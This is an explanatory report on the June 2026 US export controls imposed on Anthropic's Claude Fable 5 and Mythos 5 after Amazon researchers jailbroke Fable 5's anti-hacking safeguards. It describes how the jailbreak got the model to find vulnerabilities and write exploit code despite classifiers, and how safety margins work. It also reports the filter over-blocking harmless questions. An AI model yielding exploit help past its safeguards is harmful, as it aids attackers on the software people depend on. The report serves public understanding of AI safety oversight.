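# Export controls as a government response to how an AI developer handles safety concerns

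## What are export controls, and how could they apply to an AI model?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons and the means of making them away from hostile states and armed groups. Much of what they cover is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A machine tool, for example, can cut parts for a water pump or a missile. The exporter must obtain this permission, called a licence, before the transaction, and the government can refuse it.

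In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export control law to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic. Officials had concluded that the company did not deal properly with a reported way around a model's safeguards. The episode raised the largely new question of whether and when a government may restrict an AI developer's products or exports because of how the developer handled a safety concern.

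### The statute, the regulations and the agency

The American statute on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It replaced a 1979 law that had been defunct for most of two decades. During that time, presidents kept the rules in force through executive orders and an emergency declaration that they renewed every year, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. ECRA mostly wrote existing practice into law, so older official guidance still describes the system fairly well.

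The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain the detailed rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces them. Other agencies regulate more specialised trade; the State Department, for instance, has authority over defence articles and services.

Under the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. The controls may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security, or they may serve US foreign policy and international obligations. More specific aims include preventing terrorism, deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The infrastructure aim bears most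 directly on AI models that can help with hacking. Congress also observed that controls by one country alone are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources, and it required the system to be transparent, predictable and timely.

### What makes a licence necessary

Most American exports need no licence. A Bureau of Industry and Security guide for new exporters, last revised in August 2010, explains what can make a licence necessary.

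BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into ten broad categories and gives each entry a code. BIS lists polygraph equipment under 3A981, for example, and controls it for crime control reasons. Items under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction that are not on the list are classified as EAR99. These are mostly low-technology consumer goods, and in many situations they can be exported without a licence.

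Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on where it is going, so the exporter must check the item's code against a chart of countries. In the guide's example, a seller needed a licence to ship the polygraph to Honduras but not to Iceland. Virtually every export to an embargoed country needed permission.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend on who will use the item and for what. Even ordinary clothing can require a licence for some customers. Exporters need specific authorisation to send anything to certain parties involved in spreading nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. BIS also publishes an Entity List of parties whose involvement in a transaction can trigger a licence requirement.

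### Exports that never leave the country

Uploading software to a website, emailing a design or describing a process over the telephone can each count as an export. ECRA's definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The term "foreign person" broadly covers any organisation not formed under US law and anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual (a category that includes many refugees). An Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa is a foreign person, but would stop being one if she got a green card. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a release to her while she is a foreign person counts as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

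Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. *Deemed Export*, an advice page from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, gives the everyday examples of reading specifications or plans and hands-on training with controlled equipment.

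A deemed export can involve technology or source code (the program text that people write and read), but not object code (the form of a program that a machine runs). A foreign engineer in California can therefore run a controlled program without a deemed export taking place, while reading its source code may require a licence. Someone who types a question into an AI model looks more like the person running the program, though whether such use can legally be an export is disputed.

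### The is-informed letter

BIS normally changes the rules for everyone at once by amending the EAR, but it can also change them for a single company. ECRA directs the Commerce Department to maintain ways of telling people they need a licence, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending the regulations. An individual notice is called an is-informed letter because its recipient "is informed" of a new requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic was one.

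The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) says that an is-informed letter specifies which items or activities now need a licence, the policy BIS will use to judge applications, and how to apply. BIS also sends milder letters, such as a "red flag" letter, which warns a company that a customer may have passed goods on illegally and leaves the company to investigate. An is-informed letter is binding, and a recipient who goes ahead without a licence breaks the EAR just as if the requirement were in the published rules. ECRA allows civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, it allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

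The letter takes effect at once because the duty begins with the notice. An ordinary federal regulation usually has to wait while the agency publishes a draft and collects comments, but Congress exempted export-control functions from that procedure. Some of the rules have let BIS give notice before putting it in writing. Under one provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a signed written notice followed within two working days. The speed matters because an exporter who learned in March of a restriction due in June could ship everything in April.

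In practice the government does not make these letters public, as Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), though a public rule often follows. This is partly because a letter binds only its recipient, so BIS does not need to publish it. ECRA also keeps much of the related material, such as licence applications and the government's decisions on them, confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. The relevant congressional committees can still request this information.

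This happened in 2022, when BIS wrote to chip companies, including Nvidia, shortly before it published broad restrictions on chip exports to China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported one export lawyer's view that BIS was increasingly using the letters to control emerging technologies before it had made rules for them. He complained that the letters covered items missing from the control list and did not treat everyone equally. A company that receives a letter stops selling, while a competitor with a similar product may continue, and no published standard explains the difference.

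The power to inform exporters that they need a licence is usually limited to a specific concern about who will use an item and for what purpose. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, for example, BIS may notify an exporter that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. The June 12 letter was much broader. Just Security called its breadth unprecedented because it apparently put the models off limits to every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States.

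### Weights, answers and hosted access

Applying export controls to an AI model requires deciding what the "item" is. Export rules were developed for transfers in which one party hands an identifiable thing to another. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a model continuously available over the internet doesn't fit that description well. He asks whether the export is the model's weights, the act of producing an answer, or the capability itself. It usually helps to consider the weights, the answers and access to the model separately.

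A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are stored in files, and sending those files to a foreign laboratory resembles exporting software. This transfer is also the hardest to undo, because the recipient can copy the weights, alter them and run them where the developer cannot monitor their use. The US government could not recover them by changing its policy later.

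Some of a model's answers could in principle contain controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer explaining how to manufacture a controlled component might count, whereas a recipe or a holiday itinerary would not. A control on answers therefore has to depend on what each one contains, but a popular model produces them in enormous numbers, for people whose nationality the developer may not know.

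Hosted access means that customers send requests to a model and receive its responses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can end a customer's use of the model by closing the account, a continuing control that no seller of machine tools has. But hosted access also makes it harder to sort customers by nationality. Hoefer reports that Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The restriction on foreign access therefore cut off American customers too for a time.

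The three need different arguments. Fear that a rival state will obtain a model permanently is a reason to guard the weights. It is a weaker reason to cut off hosted access, unless outsiders can use that access to rebuild the model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. Engineers call this distillation, and Hoefer mentions it as a worry. Fear that a criminal will get help with an attack this week is a reason to restrict hosted access, and has little to do with where the weights are.

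### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These measures are the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what the safeguards are meant to block.

Jailbreaks vary considerably in seriousness. One may work only occasionally, or yield information that a search engine would also find, while another may reliably unlock help that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Judging a jailbreak's seriousness therefore requires knowing what it gets the model to do, how reliably it works, and how the model's help compares with the attacker's other tools.

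How well safeguards work also depends on how people access the model. If the developer hosts it, the developer can fix a filter for every customer at once. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can try to train it to stop refusing requests.

### A dangerous product or a careless developer

A government may restrict a model because of product risk or developer conduct, and the two complaints need different proof. Product risk means that the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Officials can investigate this by testing the model, and the result should not depend on who built it. A complaint about developer conduct is that the company learned of a danger and responded badly, perhaps by ignoring the report, playing it down or taking too long to fix the problem. Officials then need to establish what the company knew, when it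 knew it and what it did next. A company can mishandle a flaw even if its model is no more dangerous than its rivals', and a very dangerous model can come from a careful company.

Hoefer distinguishes two ways to measure product risk. An incremental approach considers whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, while a capability approach treats the presence of a sensitive ability as enough. The incremental approach spares companies from restrictions that deny an adversary nothing. There is also a serious argument for the capability approach, since a government that waits for proof may find that the ability has already spread too far to contain. ECRA leans somewhat towards the incremental approach. Besides its caution about items widely available abroad, it requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign products would make a control ineffective. Both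 approaches assess the model, and neither depends on whether its developer answered a warning promptly.

Export law is about the danger a product poses in foreign hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists five facts that exporters need to work out their obligations, and none of them concerns the exporter's own record. The facts are what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

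A developer's conduct can matter at other points in the export control system. BIS can take away a company's right to export, but under ECRA that is a penalty for breaking export law, and the company must first have notice and the opportunity for a hearing. BIS also considers the reliability of each party when it reviews a licence application, which would seem to include the exporter. A poor safety record might then count against a developer that applies for a licence, but this review does not create the need for one. A licence requirement is also an odd remedy for carelessness, because an American user can exploit an unrepaired flaw as easily as a foreign user can, and a control limited to foreign persons does not restrict the American's access.

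Hosted models make it harder to separate a product's danger from its developer's conduct. A machine tool's danger does not depend on what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a hosted model's danger depends partly on safeguards that its developer maintains from day to day. Evidence that the developer neglects those safeguards is therefore also evidence about the product, which gives officials a reasonable argument for considering conduct. To make that argument, they must show that the neglect made the model materially more dangerous, which is harder than showing that the company was slow or uncooperative.

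## What happened between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026?

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who could use them. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its later account of the episode, that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

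Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the model's response when a request looks like hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

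Glasswing had already caused friction with officials. It began in April with an earlier Mythos model and 12 American partners, then added some 40 more software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan add that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which would mean officials were considering them before anyone had reported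 the jailbreak.

Accounts of the government's attitude to the release come mainly from Anthropic's side. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object. Either account would make the order three days later more surprising.

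No general rule required government approval of AI models. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary arrangement for showing advanced models to the government before release. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models.

### How Amazon's findings reached officials

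Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it into identifying several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was.

By Herrera and Nolan's account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the White House learned of it almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted hacking could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities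 of all the most advanced models, including those from other developers.

This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, who may have had reason to play down its role. In Axios's account, Amazon acted more deliberately, calling administration officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

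Most accounts treat Amazon's report as the immediate trigger for the order, but the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes it to the administration's concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company (Fortune, 2026). These statements could both be true, since officials can act on a concern without sharing it.

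### Friday 12 June

The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that officials talked to Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 pm Eastern Time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had received no earlier warning of such a threat.

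Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models from the market. In a series of calls, chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could produce the same results, but they did not persuade officials. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI "czar", later said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, a charge central to the dispute over its conduct.

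In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the formal order, a letter, arrived at 5:21 pm. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired nearly three hours earlier. The reported times therefore suggest that the 90 minutes preceded the letter, although Spencer Fane describes them as the time Anthropic had to comply with it. If so, officials first told the company to withdraw the models and turned to export controls when it did not. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

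### What the June 12 letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so its contents are better known than those of most is-informed letters. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

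HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* states that Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too, and Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs.

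Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. He said licence applications should go through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

The letter gave little explanation for the restrictions. It cited a rule on military intelligence, and a Reuters report in Dawn said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But The Straits Times reported that Lutnick gave no basis for thinking the restrictions were necessary, and the Harvard Law Review found no explanation of which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The stated risk also did not explain why the order applied equally to a hospital in Canada and an intelligence service in Moscow.

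Anthropic therefore had to work out the government's reasons from conversations. In its statement that night, it said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives raised similar questions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether officials had first offered Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the requirement and who would decide, and they requested answers by 26 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had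 not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

American citizens in the United States lost access to Fable 5 even though the licence requirement did not bar them from using it. Anthropic later explained that this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

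Blocking particular countries would have been easier, and Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China. But a user's location does not establish whether they are a foreign person under the EAR. A French student in Boston and her American roommate may use the same internet connection, but only the student is a foreign person. Even asking for passports would not have settled every case, because green-card holders do not count as foreign persons. Business accounts add another difficulty because one account may serve staff of many nationalities.

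Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to check that many people's documents, and every mistake would have exposed the company to penalties. Anthropic could have argued that using a hosted model is not an export, but keeping the service running to test that argument would have been very risky. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

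Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could use Opus 4.8 instead. The company complied with the order but called it disproportionate. In its statement, it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set by statute. It also called the affair a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible.

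### The negotiations

Herrera and Nolan report that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks wrote over the weekend that the administration valued the company's technical abilities and thought the problem was serious but easy to resolve, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court." That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

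On Monday the technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and according to a Reuters report in Dawn, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts suggested that one reason was officials' insistence on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If officials did make that demand, Anthropic could not have met it. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no complete technical fix is known.

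By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal that would restore both models and include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous. On 23 June, the litigation-technology company Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over its loss of access, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

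*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction. Amodei had a difficult relationship with the administration, partly because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Tom Brown, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials instead. According to the same people, officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their security concerns.

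### The 26 June exemption

Lutnick sent his second letter, this time to Brown, on Friday 26 June. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter's central provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the requirement for Anthropic to have a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

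The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). That was fewer than the about 200 firms that had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June. The exemption allowed Anthropic to serve an entire qualifying institution without finding out which of its engineers were foreign.

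The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order made some sense, because officials could vet a list of named organisations, whereas Fable 5 would be open to anyone who signed up, so its safety depended much more on the filters that Amazon's researchers had got around.

Lutnick wrote that, in return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he gave no details. He reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed. He also reserved the right to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", so any customer in the annex could lose its exemption without having done anything wrong.

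### The 30 June withdrawal and its terms

The third letter, again to Brown, came on Tuesday 30 June and ended the licence requirement for exports and in-country transfers of both models. The New York Times saw a copy, and GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models* summarises its report. Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). His wording is notable because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

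The letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report any malicious activity to the government.

These promises are broad, and Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms have not been disclosed. The second promise is also broader than the original order, which concerned only two named models.

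Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement that day, describing a mix of existing work and new proposals. It would give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let the government test the safeguards Anthropic built in response. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Separately, it was drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

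The company had also worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account of the government's view is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the praise includes the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick imposed the controls.

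It is uncertain which of these steps satisfied the department. Axios reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. None of the published terms required the company to check nationality, Fable 5 returned to users around the world, and the new classifier applies to Americans and foreigners alike. This suggests that officials mainly wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and cooperate more closely, and that they used the restriction on foreign persons to get it to do so.

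In its letter, the department reserved the right to reconsider its decisions and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Only the second condition depends on Anthropic's behaviour. Spencer Fane found no defined criteria for bringing the controls back, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. By September Lutnick was satisfied with the company's performance, telling an interviewer, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

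Fable 5 returned on Wednesday 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic said the same day that it had restored access to Mythos 5, though on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to the wider group of Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. News reports put the length of the suspension between "two weeks", in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and about three. The export controls were in force from 12 to 30 June, and the public had no access to Fable 5 from the night of 12 June until 1 July.

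## How serious was the safety concern, and did the developer mishandle it?

Anthropic and the administration agreed that Mythos 5 was dangerous in the wrong hands and that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much of Mythos's hacking ability the researchers had gained access to, and about what Anthropic should have done once officials raised the alarm.

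### The government's case

David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He found this inconsistent for a company that calls itself safety-first and, he said, had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

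Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak was not serious. According to TechSpot, Sacks replied that it was "difficult to fathom" how that could be true of a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks was well placed to know, but his account is second-hand. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

Unnamed officials complained mainly about Anthropic's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Another official told Politico that the administration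 had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These complaints are about the developer's conduct and do little to establish that its product is risky. The evidence of risk starts with tests of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Senator Mark Warner described a more alarming test, according to a report in The Economist relayed by TechSpot. He said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No government agency has confirmed this.

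Results like these explain why officials would worry about even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards. But they come from Mythos without Fable 5's filters, so they indicate what an attacker might gain if the filters failed completely. They don't show how far Amazon's technique had made the filters fail.

The NSA's reported check of Amazon's findings might settle that, but the public knows of it only secondhand. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* says the White House asked the agency to audit the findings and that the NSA concluded the guardrails could be stripped away. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico, reports that a senior White House official said the NSA "verified" what Amazon found. Anthropic accepts that the technique worked, so verifying that much would not contradict the company, but a finding that the technique removed the guardrails altogether would.

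Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited in Nolan (2026), *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*. Semafor could not say what evidence the officials had. The other version of the suspicion was that the group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a different problem, because better filters on Fable 5 would not stop someone who could already use the less restricted model.

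### Anthropic's case

On the night of the order, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Other public models could find them without any bypass. The company added that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

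On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tested eight other models on the report's single exploit demonstration and said all of them could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

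This is the most specific evidence that either side has published, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It named the models in its announcement but didn't give their success rates, which matter because a model that finds a flaw on the first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty attempts.

The comparison establishes that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. Even with better reporting, it would not show that they could match everything Fable 5 might do once someone had used the same technique. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The natural check would be to use the technique on much harder code, with flaws that the weaker models miss, but neither side has published such a test.

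### What outside experts made of Amazon's report

Anthropic privately gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws. She has worked for Microsoft and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers worked with open-source code containing publicly known flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, Fable 5 found flaws, fixed them and tested the fixes, which is work defenders need every day. She denies that this was a bypass.

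Her judgement carries weight because she had read the report, which few outsiders had. She was not neutral about the order, since she signed the open letter against it, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also said he had reviewed the research. TechSpot reports that he found "some valid findings" but no unique capabilities that could justify such a reaction. He was not neutral either, since he had organised the open letter.

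Stamos's view seems more accurate than Moussouris's denial. Fable 5 refused to help when the researchers first asked, so its safeguards were meant to stop the request but did not. Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Kahn (2026) also points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. But he concludes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack without human help.

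Dozens of other practitioners agreed that the reported jailbreaks revealed no unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their number makes this evidence look stronger than it is because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper, so they were judging from published descriptions and their general knowledge of AI models.

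Anthropic's own rules make the single exploit demonstration harder to dismiss than the rest of Amazon's finding. In a post after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Most of what Amazon reported counts as low-risk, because it involved finding flaws that other models can already find. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block it. The demonstration looks closer to that category. It may have been harmless, since a script that checks whether a repair worked can look much like one that exploits the flaw, but a careful developer would want to investigate that kind of output.

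### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

Anthropic's explanation of the bypass depends on what it calls a safety margin. A classifier cannot perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so the company sets it to also block many requests that are probably harmless. With this margin, a jailbreak may get some blocked requests answered without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says that Fable 5 has a larger margin than any of its earlier models, and that every jailbreak reported so far has stayed within the margin or gone only slightly beyond it.

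*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that at launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. This caution is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic did not take safety seriously, but it doesn't show that the filters were hard to get around, because a filter can stop many innocent questions and still miss a cleverly worded harmful one.

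The new classifier's block rate of over 99% is Anthropic's own figure. The company does not say how many attempts it is based on, how well the classifier handles variations on Amazon's technique, or how many additional harmless requests it stops. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which seems to have been wrong, at least for this technique. She also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, and that seems to have been right.

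By Anthropic's account, other models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests. If so, the new classifier may do little to keep those particular results from an attacker. Its value would be in stopping the technique from reaching capabilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic says its tests did not show the technique doing this.

CAISI tested the safeguards but does not appear to have published a statement of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* cites Anthropic as the source for CAISI's "extraordinarily strong" verdict. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so it had no evident reason to flatter the company, and it would be surprising if Anthropic had misreported the view of an agency it was trying to placate. But without CAISI's methods or results, outsiders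 cannot tell whether it tested how far Amazon's technique could go.

### Scoring the jailbreak

The industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, which helps explain how two groups could reach opposite conclusions from the same report. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft severity scale. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower.

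The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, first as Anthropic and its supporters describe it and then as officials do.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | None, because weaker public models gave the same results | High, because the technique opened up Mythos's hacking abilities |
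| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Narrow | Broad, if it removed the guardrails generally |
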